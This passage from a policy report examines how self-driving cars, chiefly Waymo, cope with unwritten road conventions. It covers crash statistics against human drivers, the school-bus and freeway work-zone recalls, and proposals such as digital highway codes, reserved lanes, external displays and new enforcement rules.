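The new behaviour is inconsistent. Chris Ludwick, the Waymo product director, told Bindley that the cars had learned to cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck. But the 23 Waymos held up behind a van in November 2026 stayed on their side of the line. The cars' software may have classified crossing there as unsafe, or the rule may not have covered that street.

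It is also unclear whether assertive driving has put pedestrians at greater risk. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation found close calls between Waymos and pedestrians or cyclists. But assertive driving, hesitation or a failure to detect someone could each cause a close call, and a list of incidents doesn't show which one did.

### Movement that others can read

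Much of the engineering work on adaptation is about predicting what people will do. The video studies suggest that a car also has to move in a way that lets people predict what it will do. Even if the car beside the family had predicted exactly when they would start to walk, its 11-second stop would still have looked like an invitation to cross.

A car could show that it will give way by slowing early and stopping well short of the crossing point, or that it will go first by holding its speed. A slow, constant creep, like that of the yielding car in the virtual-reality experiment, could mean either. Robot designers have tried curved paths for a similar reason, because a curve can show where a robot is heading sooner than a straight line does.

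The car also has to respond quickly to other people's offers. Pelikan argues that if people are making room, the system should accelerate and take the opportunity. This is risky, because a car that mistakes a pause for an offer could drive at someone. The car could start promptly but move slowly, with room to brake, so that the other person sees it has accepted and can still correct a mistake.

If a self-driving car always yields, making its movements clearer also makes it easier to exploit. The car therefore needs to show just as clearly when it is going first, while keeping enough room to stop if someone steps out anyway.

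## Crash statistics, recalls and regulators' orders

Researchers estimate how often self-driving cars crash, which video can't show, by dividing a fleet's crashes by the miles it has driven. They then compare that rate with the rate for human drivers. Recalls and regulators' orders deal with specific faults, including some that have not yet injured anyone and so barely affect the crash rate.

### Waymo's crashes compared with people's

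*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, supported the work. In about 50 million miles, the Waymos had 64 crashes serious enough for the study to count, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

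It is difficult to decide which crashes to count. During those years, the federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), made companies report almost any contact, however slight. People often don't report crashes, even when someone is injured, and more than half of all US crashes in 2019 were never reported to the police. Comparing the raw numbers would therefore make self-driving cars look much worse than they are.

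Teoh and colleagues merged duplicates among 1,692 reports from all companies, leaving 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, that weren't really crashes, or in which a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company's name on the side of the vehicle. They judged that only 22% would have been reported, even with the "maybe" cases included.

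The researchers took human drivers' crashes from state police records and their mileage from federal figures. They left out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

Judging whether a crash was reportable from a short description is subjective, but police involvement gives the researchers' judgements some support. The reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes that the researchers considered reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

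The table shows some of the results. The last column gives Waymo's rate as a percentage of the human rate, with the 95% confidence interval (the range reasonably compatible with the data). The two rows on rear-end crashes cover only two-vehicle crashes.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate as % of human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
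| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 32 (25–40) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 39 (26–59) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 23 (12–45) |
| Ran into the car ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 9 (2–37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 60 (35–103) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 119 (38–369) |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 24 (3–169) |
| Someone injured | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 19 (11–32) |

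The overall difference is too large to be luck. Unfortunately, the numbers for cyclists and pedestrians, who depend heavily on unwritten conventions, are too small to support a conclusion either way. The results also varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, based on just two crashes.

The comparison is imperfect. The human figures cover whole urban areas, including places where Waymo didn't operate. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Injuries are probably less likely on slow streets, although minor crashes may be more likely on busy ones.

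The injury figure is lower partly because 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed had nobody inside. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it doesn't mean the car drove better. Teoh and colleagues point out that the benefit could disappear if robotaxis add traffic.

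Waymo's own figures cover more driving. In September 2026 it reported 271 million driverless miles (Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). It also reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). This implies about 185 injury crashes instead of 1,026. In earlier studies, Waymo's researchers added an estimate of the crashes that people don't report, instead of discarding Waymo's minor ones. The two methods give almost the same reduction in injuries, 81% and 82%.

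Waymo drove about four-fifths of its 271 million miles after the IIHS data end, so those miles include the period when it made its cars more assertive. If assertive driving had eliminated most of Waymo's advantage, the newer figure should have been clearly worse. A smaller effect, or one limited to crosswalks, could still not show up in the average.

Both comparisons depend on mileage that Waymo chose to publish. Other robotaxi companies publish little or none, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Cruise, for example, had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the same data, but without its mileage that count is little help in judging how safe its cars were.

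### When the driver behind doesn't expect a stop

A self-driving car that stops where a person would keep going may surprise the driver behind. If this happens often, we might expect people to run into Waymos more than they run into each other.

In two-car crashes, human drivers rear-ended a Waymo 13 times, and Waymos rear-ended another vehicle twice. At the human crash rate, there would have been about 22 of each over the same distance. Crashes in which the car was hit from behind made up 20% of Waymo's crashes, compared with 11% for human drivers, mainly because Waymos have so few crashes of other types. A list of Waymo crashes can therefore make it seem that people constantly run into the cars, even though this happens less often per mile than it does to human-driven cars.

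The best estimate of the reduction is 40%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase. ScienceBlog's summary of a study of Waymo's crashes up to January 2025 also describes the rear-end results as more nuanced than those for most other crash types.

None of this shows that surprising stops are harmless, because the crash rate combines their effect with that of gentler braking and can't separate the two. A car that leaves plenty of room ahead can usually brake gently, which gives the driver behind more time to react. If gentler braking alone would have cut the number of crashes from 22 to 8, surprising stops could have caused another five, and the total would still be 13.

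Limited evidence suggests that some self-driving cars contribute to these crashes. Across all companies, Teoh and colleagues found 53 reportable crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. The self-driving car hit the other vehicle in only three, but the researchers judged it to be the main or possible main contributor in seven. So in at least four crashes, it may have been largely to blame even though the other vehicle hit it. Needless stops could explain this, but so could cutting in front of other vehicles. Some of these self-driving cars also had a safety driver.

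Minor bumps are harder still to assess because there is no good record of how often human drivers bump each other in similar ways. The companies reported another 209 crashes of this type that the researchers thought too slight for a person to report, so surprising stops might cause many dents without raising the rate in the table.

To settle the question, researchers would need to know how often each car braked sharply, why, and how often someone then hit it. They would also need the same records from human-driven cars on the same streets. Companies have much of this information for their own fleets, but nearly all the crash descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read were partly blacked out.

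### The school-bus recall

In Texas, as in other states, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its flashing red lights or stop arm, and stay stopped. Waymo's software was supposed to obey this rule. The company had also designed it not to hold up "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses, much as a considerate driver lets a bus pull out.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how the two aims conflicted. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then drive on to clear the path, even though the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

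The cars already had the feature for making way, but it hadn't caused this problem until the new prediction method triggered it in the wrong situation. Testing each part separately might not have revealed the fault, because a prediction that is good enough for most traffic can be dangerous when another part of the software acts on it.

In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past it. Waymo found this case through its own monitoring. Police or school authorities issued 12 citations for the same fault between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the agency to open an investigation on 17 October.

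Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had it by 17 November. Waymo's safety board then considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and on 2 December decided to recall the vehicles anyway. The company knew of no collisions.

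The correction requires a car to stay stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing, even if the car seems to be blocking another vehicle.

Waymo had programmed its cars to make way for buses but left out some of the exceptions. A person who makes way for buses knows without being told not to do so while children are getting on, and that a bus with its lights flashing isn't about to leave, so she isn't holding it up. An engineer who adds a convention to an agent therefore has to specify what overrides it, and check this again when another part of the software changes. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer made the opposite mistake and learned prohibitions that didn't exist. Waymo's mistake is more dangerous, because a car that gets out of the way when it should wait can drive past children who are crossing.

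### After the correction

The Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district asked the company to stop operating near schools when children were arriving or leaving. Waymo refused, saying its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The update did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet.

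*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but doesn't regulate vehicles. On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin had stopped with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers then passed the bus.

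The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan. While it waited, a fourth driver went past. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove on past the bus. The driver behind followed.

The software had stopped correctly and requested help, so this wasn't the fault in the recall. The remote assistant, who was meant to prevent mistakes, caused this one by giving a wrong answer. It is unclear what the assistant could see or why the answer was wrong. Still, a remote assistant is only useful if the car can reject an answer that conflicts with strong evidence, or at least request a second person's answer before passing a bus.

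The incident also shows how dangerous it can be for a car to copy local drivers' bad habits. People were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus, so a car that learned from the traffic on that street that morning would have learned not to stop for school buses.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether an earlier recall worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and most of the incidents that prompted it happened after the company said the correction was complete (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 school-bus violations and schools in Atlanta six (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March.

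These numbers don't show whether the original fault remained. The correction may have fixed it completely while other faults, or mistakes by other assistants, caused similar incidents. The danger to a child getting off the bus is much the same either way, but what Waymo has to change depends on the cause. The absence of citations is encouraging, though the number of citations also depends on how many buses have cameras and how often anyone acts on the footage.

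### Closed lanes and a police traffic break

A second problem also returned after Waymo had tried to correct it. On 18 May 2026, Waymos drove into active construction zones on California freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars passing signs that said the ramp was closed. In the recall that followed in June, NHTSA warned that the software might let a car enter a closed zone and "continue driving at speed". Waymo restricted freeway trips while it worked on software to recognise and avoid such zones.

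By autumn the cars were back on freeways, and the problem recurred:

- **1 October to 6 November.** Waymo recorded eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes.
- **5 November.** Three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.
- **6 November.** A Waymo trying to get past the police traffic break on Interstate 280 drove briefly on the shoulder before officers blocked it.
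- **9 November.** Waymo recorded three more closed-lane incidents.
- **11 November.** California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driverless operation on every freeway in the state.

The count of closed-lane incidents comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The department called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", mainly because cars kept entering places where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department took into account the restrictions and corrections Waymo had put in place after May. The freeway ban lasts until the company shows that it has fixed the problems, but its cars can still use ordinary streets.

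Waymo then stopped using freeways in the rest of the country as well. It had offered freeway trips in five areas, including Phoenix and Miami (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The halt to its California freeway trips was the second that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for the closed-lane problem and was keeping its cars off freeways, which is a crude form of redesign. Road agencies could also send the cars machine-readable data on work zones, so that the cars wouldn't have to rely on cones and signs alone.

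The other recall concerned intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to it. A Waymo had been following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, the day of the traffic break and almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

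None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. That is partly reassuring, since the cars can still detect and avoid people in a zone they shouldn't have entered. But workers on a closed road position themselves and their equipment assuming that no traffic is coming. A car that avoids one worker could still force a truck driver to brake or make someone step into danger.

### Rules, directions and conventions

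The incidents involved different kinds of mistake.

| Incident | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The software put making way for other vehicles above staying stopped | Written rule misapplied |
| School bus, January 2026 | A remote assistant wrongly said that there was no school bus with active signals | Written rule misapplied, through human error |
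| Freeway work zones, 2026 | Cars entered lanes that the road authority had closed | Written rule misapplied |
| Intersection directed by hand | A car didn't keep to an officer's directions once something hid the officer | Human direction misread |
| Traffic break, November 2026 | A car tried to pass patrol cars that were holding traffic back | Human direction misread and tacit convention missed |

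Most of the failures in the table involve written rules. Regulators and police mainly record violations of the law, so the table doesn't show how common missed conventions are. The 23 Waymos that waited behind a parked van in San Francisco broke no traffic law by staying on their side of the line, so nobody had grounds to cite them. A car that confuses a family at the kerb doesn't appear in a recall report unless the confusion leads to a crash.

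Applying a written rule also takes unwritten knowledge. When an officer tells you to stop and a lorry then passes between you, you assume you still have to wait. The law gives the officer authority over traffic, but drivers work out for themselves how long an instruction lasts. It isn't public exactly how Waymo's software handled losing sight of the officer. If it went back to the ordinary rules of the intersection, it followed them when they didn't apply.

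The traffic break is the clearest case of a missing convention. Hogan recalls being confused by his first one after he moved to California. A patrol car was weaving across the lanes in front of him with its lights on, and nobody had told him what this meant. He slowed down and stayed behind it, because an officer driving like that was unlikely to want anyone to pass.

He behaved correctly without knowing the convention because he knew something more general about police cars and treated his own confusion as a reason to be careful. Engineers could, and probably should, teach a car to recognise traffic breaks specifically, but they can't list every signal an officer might improvise. A broader default, such as staying behind emergency vehicles that are controlling the road, would cover more cases, though it would sometimes leave a robotaxi waiting behind an ambulance that had merely pulled over.

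Another incident may also involve a tacit convention. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked car at drop-off time, when other children, a crossing guard and several other double-parked cars were nearby. Both federal agencies opened investigations. Many drivers would slow well below the speed limit in such a place, even with no child in the road, because they know one might run out. Whether a careful person would have hit the child too depends on details such as the car's speed and when the child came into view.

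### Why a good average can hide these failures

The crash rates and the recalls are compatible, partly because they measure different things. A Waymo that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything adds miles to its record but no crash. The IIHS comparison also left out freeways, so it couldn't have revealed the work-zone problem.

Even if these situations did lead to many crashes, a Waymo's overall crash rate could stay well below the human rate. Suppose that 1% of its miles involve something unusual, such as a closed lane or an officer directing traffic, and that on those miles it crashes at ten times the overall human rate. On the other 99%, it keeps its rate of 1.28 per million miles. The combined rate would be about 1.67, still 59% below the human rate of 4.06, even though the car would be much more dangerous than a person around road workers.

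Nobody can say whether the real figures look like this, because no published data show how often the cars meet such situations. The eleven closed-lane incidents in 40 days should be compared with the number of closed lanes the cars encountered. Waymo completed about 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026, which makes eleven seem like very few, but that total doesn't show how often the cars came to a closed lane. Eleven mistakes in 100,000 encounters would be a much better record than eleven in 500. To compare the cars with people, we would also need to know how often human drivers enter closed lanes by mistake.

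Rare but severe harm is even harder to measure. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 over that distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have about a one-in-three chance of having none. The study is strong evidence that Waymos crash less, but on its own it is very weak evidence about deaths. Waymo's larger dataset gives better grounds for confidence about serious crashes. *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (CarScoops, 2026) reports that the company puts its rate of such crashes 95% below that of human drivers.

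A software update can also spread a mistake through a whole fleet. When Waymo changed its prediction software, thousands of cars acquired the same fault within weeks, and three of its cars drove into the same closure near Burlingame. Updates spread corrections too. Waymo had updated every car eight weeks after the first known school-bus incident. Human drivers, such as the five who drove past the bus in Austin, can't be corrected this way.

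Some people think regulators hold self-driving cars to an unfair standard. Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of state highway safety offices, complained that people expect the cars "to be flawless" while accepting human drivers' terrible record (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). This is a good argument against banning robotaxis over a few alarming videos, but it is less persuasive against an order like California's, which targeted a specific hazard that had returned after an attempted fix and still allowed the cars on other roads.

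Teoh and colleagues add that beating the human average doesn't make a car "safe", because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard, and perhaps a fairer one for road workers, who didn't choose to share a closed lane with a robotaxi.

The order will also lead some passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway to drive themselves or ride with a human driver. If Waymo's safety advantage on city streets extends to open freeways, some of those trips will be more dangerous than they would have been in a Waymo. Judging whether the ban prevents more harm than it causes would require crash rates for Waymo and human drivers on the same freeways, and an estimate of the risk to workers.

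## Trials and history of redesigned roads and traffic rules

California's November order keeps Waymos out of closed freeway lanes by barring them from freeways. Other redesigns would let the cars stay on freeways but change the traffic rules, the road, the outside of the cars or how police deal with them.

### A digital highway code

One way to stop relying on an unwritten convention is to write it down. FiveAI, a British company working on self-driving software, called for a public, machine-readable and complete set of "traffic laws and driving codes and conventions", which it called a *digital highway code*, according to Out-Law News' *Driverless cars*. FiveAI wanted the code to specify when a car may cross the centre line to get round an obstruction, when it may drive onto the pavement, when it should let others merge, and what it should do if traffic lights fail.

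Whiteside (2019), in *towards a digital highway code*, proposed that such a code define both safe and good driving. A car drives safely if it neither crashes nor makes others crash, so long as other drivers behave as a model of them predicts. Good driving includes keeping traffic moving. For example, the Highway Code advises letting drivers in and out of side roads, because blocking them adds to congestion. People follow this advice by feel, but software needs a rule for how many cars to let in before the queue behind it becomes the bigger problem.

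Traffic Technology Today's *ITS-UK recommends a digital highway code for CAVs* reports that a British transport technology society wanted the code to also cover how other road users should behave around automated vehicles.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, thought a digital highway code might be desirable but "extremely difficult to produce". According to Out-Law News, this was because many exceptions to the rules exist only in drivers' common sense and personal values, and in prosecutors' decisions about whom to charge. The Commissions asked the public when an automated vehicle should be allowed to mount the pavement, break the speed limit or edge through a group of pedestrians.

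*Automated Vehicles* (2022), the final recommendations of the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, proposed a forum where developers, regulators and road-user groups could discuss how to adapt traffic rules. The forum could advise governments but not change the rules itself.

The British government has since drafted a set of principles much shorter than a complete code. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a Department for Transport consultation, lists ten for deciding whether a self-driving vehicle is safe enough to use. One is to follow traffic law and the Highway Code, and another is to behave in a way that other road users understand. These two can conflict, for example when a driver flashes her headlights to let someone go first.

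The draft also says that developers who use data from human drivers should choose drivers who follow traffic rules. This sensibly keeps speeding out of the data, but a developer who applied it strictly would also exclude most of the evidence about what a headlight flash means. The final version is due to go to Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

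### Passing a stopped van

A digital highway code would have to specify, for example, when a self-driving car may cross a solid line into the oncoming lane to pass a van stopped in its own.

Germany's written rule forbids drivers to cross or straddle a solid line and requires them to keep to the right of it if it divides the two directions of traffic. A chapter in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2023), describes how legal experts searched for rules that courts had added. They examined 173 decisions, found 35 that laid down a rule, and extracted 21 rules from them, although the chapter elsewhere gives the total as 16. Eleven legal commentaries supplied four more rules.

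One of the rules, which covers the van, lets a driver cross the line to pass a parked vehicle, or one that has stopped for more than a short time, if this doesn't endanger other traffic. The rule comes from a 1960 decision by a court in Hamm. The court insisted that drivers have no discretion over whether to obey the line, but the exception leaves them to judge what counts as a short time.

The table compares the German rules with rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code, as given in *Lines and lane markings on the road*.

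| What the driver has to judge | What the rules provide | What software still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Has the van stopped for long enough? | Germany excludes short stops; Britain requires only that the vehicle is stationary | A number of seconds, or evidence such as an empty driver's seat |
| Is it waiting to turn? | In Germany, you may not cross the line to pass a vehicle waiting to turn left | A way to tell waiting from parking |
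| Is crossing necessary? | Germany requires a compelling reason; Britain says "if necessary" | The space left in the lane and the clearance the van needs |
| Is it safe? | Germany requires no danger to others; Britain requires a clear road | A clear distance and an assumption about oncoming speeds |

The last row alone takes some arithmetic. Suppose the car needs six seconds and 30 metres to pass the van, and the code adds a two-second margin. An oncoming car at 30 mph covers about 107 metres in those eight seconds, so the road must be clear for at least 137 metres. If the oncoming car is travelling at 40 mph, the distance rises to about 173 metres.

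Suppose a bend limits the view to 100 metres. The car can never meet the condition and has to wait until the van leaves. A human driver would probably edge out and count on oncoming drivers to slow down, which is another unwritten convention. For the car to do the same, its code would have to permit crossing without knowing that the road is clear, and specify how slowly to go.

Pedestrians also rely on the line. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) lists twenty of the German court-made rules. Under one of them, a pedestrian crossing the road may trust that no vehicle is coming from the left on the far side of the line. A car that goes round the van could come from that direction, so it has to look out for pedestrians who may legally assume it isn't there.

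Another rule forbids stopping within three metres of a solid line. Most cars can get through a three-metre gap without touching the line, so the exception matters mainly when the van's driver has already broken a rule.

### Turning rules into software

Programmers can represent an exception as a layer on top of a base rule. In an example from *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), the base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception permits crossing it to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". This layering sets which rule takes priority, but someone still has to define "caution".

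Zin and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the translation by asking GPT-4.1 to write each of the twenty German rules in Prolog, a programming language for logical reasoning. Given examples to imitate, the model got 12 right from ordinary English and 11 from a more rigid form of English. When instructed to identify who is doing what, describe the scene and then write the code, it got 15 right.

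GPT-4.1's mistakes included writing "and" where the rule meant "or". No method captured the rule that a driver shouldn't start to overtake where the road is too narrow to pass without crossing the line. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and current ones may well make fewer such errors.

Vagueness is harder to remove. The model turned phrases such as "safe distance" into conditions with the same name and no number. One of the twenty rules lets drivers cross the line "in exceptional cases" without defining them. A program can reproduce that rule faithfully and still not enable a car to work out whether a parked van counts as an exceptional case. A better model could suggest a threshold, but choosing one means deciding how much risk to put on oncoming drivers.

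The model must also identify which legal provisions apply. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that language models can easily make mistakes in doing this because there are so many situations and provisions.

### What happens to discretion

*Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) argues that coding the rules of the road would change them. People distinguish between what they must do, what they should do and what they usually do, but software might give all three the same force. For example, police tolerate some speeding, while a program needs a fixed limit. A company working in many cities also has a reason to use the same rule in all of them, even where local customs differ.

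In a survey that Tennant and colleagues cite, 88% of 8,971 people in 15 countries agreed that the road has unwritten rules. Most also thought that drivers need common sense to apply rules, written or unwritten, to a particular situation.

Writing a convention down doesn't necessarily remove discretion. The British government wrote down driving conventions in 1931, when it published the first Highway Code as "a code of good manners". Much of the current Code is only advice, though a court can count a breach of it against a driver. Drivers kept their discretion because they could act first and explain later if anyone complained.

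A developer has to decide what the car will do before it meets the van. One engineer told Tennant and colleagues that the law often settles liability only after a crash, and objected, "you cannot work like this in a robotic car. Tell me in advance!" So the loss of discretion comes largely from automation itself. Even without a digital highway code, a company has to choose a threshold, and it may do so without telling anyone.

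Drivers' discretion isn't always worth keeping. Tennant and colleagues cite research in which drivers were less likely to yield to pedestrians from some racial groups. Requiring cars to yield to everyone on the same terms would be an improvement, provided the cars detected everyone equally well.

A stronger reason for concern is that rules written for self-driving cars may end up governing human drivers. The driving-technology company Mobileye has a set of formulas for safe driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Tennant and colleagues quote an editorial from Intel, then Mobileye's owner, suggesting that such principles might become a "formal, enforceable and binding contract". A driver who departed from the formulas might then get the blame for a crash, even though she drove as people normally do there and nobody had asked her about the change.

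### Data from the road

Road authorities can also send information directly to cars. Soni, Reshad and Kotilainen, working on a project for European road authorities, describe digital traffic rules and maps accurate to a few centimetres. A digital record of a work zone could give its position, closed lanes, start and end times, and whether workers are present. A car could then plan to leave a closed lane before its cameras detected a cone.

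Such a record is accurate only if the crew keeps it up to date. If the crew starts early or moves the cones, the data may show an open lane where people are working. The safe response is for the car to obey whichever is more restrictive, the data or the cones. An outdated closure then causes a detour. An outdated "open" does no harm as long as the car recognises the cones, so the data can back up the car's ability to read a work zone but can't replace it.

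Traffic lights can also broadcast by radio their colour and the seconds until it changes, which would help when glare or a lorry hides the light. However, the broadcast wouldn't reveal that another driver is about to run the red, or that an officer has taken over the junction. Unless it had a battery, it would also fail along with the light in a power cut like the one that stopped Waymos in San Francisco, and the cars would then need the conventions for a dead traffic light.

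Both systems would help most with planned or routine events, and the police traffic break on Interstate 280 was neither. Officers could in principle send a message when they start a traffic break, but they would have to do it while weaving across several lanes.

Speed cameras, an older roadside technology, show that a redesign can work and still provoke resistance. In an evaluation that Tennant and colleagues cite, the cameras reduced crashes causing death or serious injury by more than a third. During the *gilets jaunes* protests of 2018 and 2019, people vandalised more than half of the speed cameras in France.

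### A lane for self-driving cars

A lane reserved for self-driving cars would remove many of their encounters with human drivers, though not those where cars enter or leave the lane. It would also take space from everyone else, so its value depends on how many cars can use it.

Suppose a freeway carries 6,000 vehicles an hour in one direction, spread evenly across three lanes, and the authority reserves one of those lanes.

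| Self-driving share of traffic | Vehicles per hour in the reserved lane | Vehicles per hour in each other lane |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 2,850 |
| 20% | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 33% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 1,500 |

Each lane carried 2,000 vehicles before the change, so other drivers are worse off until self-driving cars make up a third of the traffic. In general, if the authority reserves one of *n* lanes, other drivers break even when self-driving cars make up 1/*n* of the traffic. That is half on a road with two lanes each way and a quarter on one with four.

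The lane can reduce total delay before that, because people in the reserved lane save time. Suppose self-driving cars follow each other closely enough that each takes up half the usual space, and that delay rises in proportion to crowding. Then the time saved in the reserved lane exceeds the time lost in the others once self-driving cars make up more than about 21% of traffic. Between 21% and 33%, total delay falls, but human drivers lose time.

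The overall break-even share depends heavily on the assumption about delay. Traffic planners often assume that delay rises with the fourth power of traffic, since a nearly full road slows down sharply. Under that rule, the share rises to about 28%. It would be even higher if we counted people instead of vehicles, because robotaxis often drive empty.

These figures come from a simplified model that leaves out lane changes and the possibility that self-driving cars would also save space in ordinary lanes. Still, a reserved lane would clearly leave other drivers worse off at 5%. An authority could let buses share the lane at first so that it carried more people, but the cars would then have to coordinate with bus drivers.

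### Signs on the outside of the car

A driverless car can't wave a pedestrian across, but a display on the car can light up or show a message when it is giving way. Such a display could have helped the family that waited 11 seconds beside a stopped car. A message that the car was about to move might have kept them on the pavement.

The same sign could cause new confusion. If it says "Walk" and two people are waiting on opposite sides of the road, each may think it is meant for her. The car also can't guarantee that the driver in the next lane will stop. A message about what the car is doing, such as "stopping", is safer than an instruction, though children and people who don't read the language may understand neither, and blind pedestrians would need a sound.

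Pedestrians may also rely on a display too much. In simulator tests, some people who had learned to trust one stepped out when it came on, even though the car wasn't slowing down. They might have been more careful on a real street, as drivers in the robot-car experiments were when they knew the cars were real. But a pedestrian who sees hundreds of correct signals has less and less reason to check the car's speed, so she could be unprepared for a rare failure.

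Braking early is a more reliable signal than a display because the car is already slowing to a stop, while a display can be wrong. A display therefore seems most useful for confirming what the car's movement already suggests. Companies would also need to use the same signals, or a colour that means "go ahead" on one robotaxi could mean "I'm going" on another.

### Citing and directing a car with no driver

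When San Bruno police stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, there was no driver to ticket. California's rules changed in July 2026, when the main provisions of Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, took effect. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The department can then look for patterns across the fleet.

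The law also lets emergency officials send a company the boundaries of an area to avoid. Within two minutes, the company must direct its cars to leave or stay out of the area. That should help at a fire or a burst water main. It would be slow for a traffic break, since a car doing 65 mph covers more than two miles in two minutes.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission recommended that Great Britain send traffic offences by self-driving vehicles to a specialist regulator. A human driver who stops in a box junction may get a £130 fine. If a self-driving car stopped there, the company behind it would get no automatic fine. The regulator would first find out why the car had stopped and then choose a response, from an informal warning to withdrawing permission for the vehicle to drive itself.

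This keeps some of the discretion that a digital highway code might remove. The regulator could excuse a car that had stopped in the junction to let an ambulance through. It could also order a change to the software, which would do more good than a fine if thousands of cars had the same fault. But other drivers may find it unfair that they are fined immediately for a mistake while a company can discuss it with the regulator first.

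Under the British draft principles of 2026, vehicles should detect and respond safely to instructions from emergency services and other authorised officials, but companies can choose how. An officer's hand signals would still work on every vehicle in the road, while a message to one company would reach only that company's vehicles. Because improvised directions matter so often, a digital channel should supplement hand signals, so that officers can stop a car without knowing who made it.

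### Sweden changes sides

Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right is one of the cleanest historical tests of redesign. About 83% of voters rejected the change in a 1955 referendum. Parliament approved it anyway in 1963, partly because neighbouring countries drove on the right and most Swedish cars already had their steering wheels on the left.

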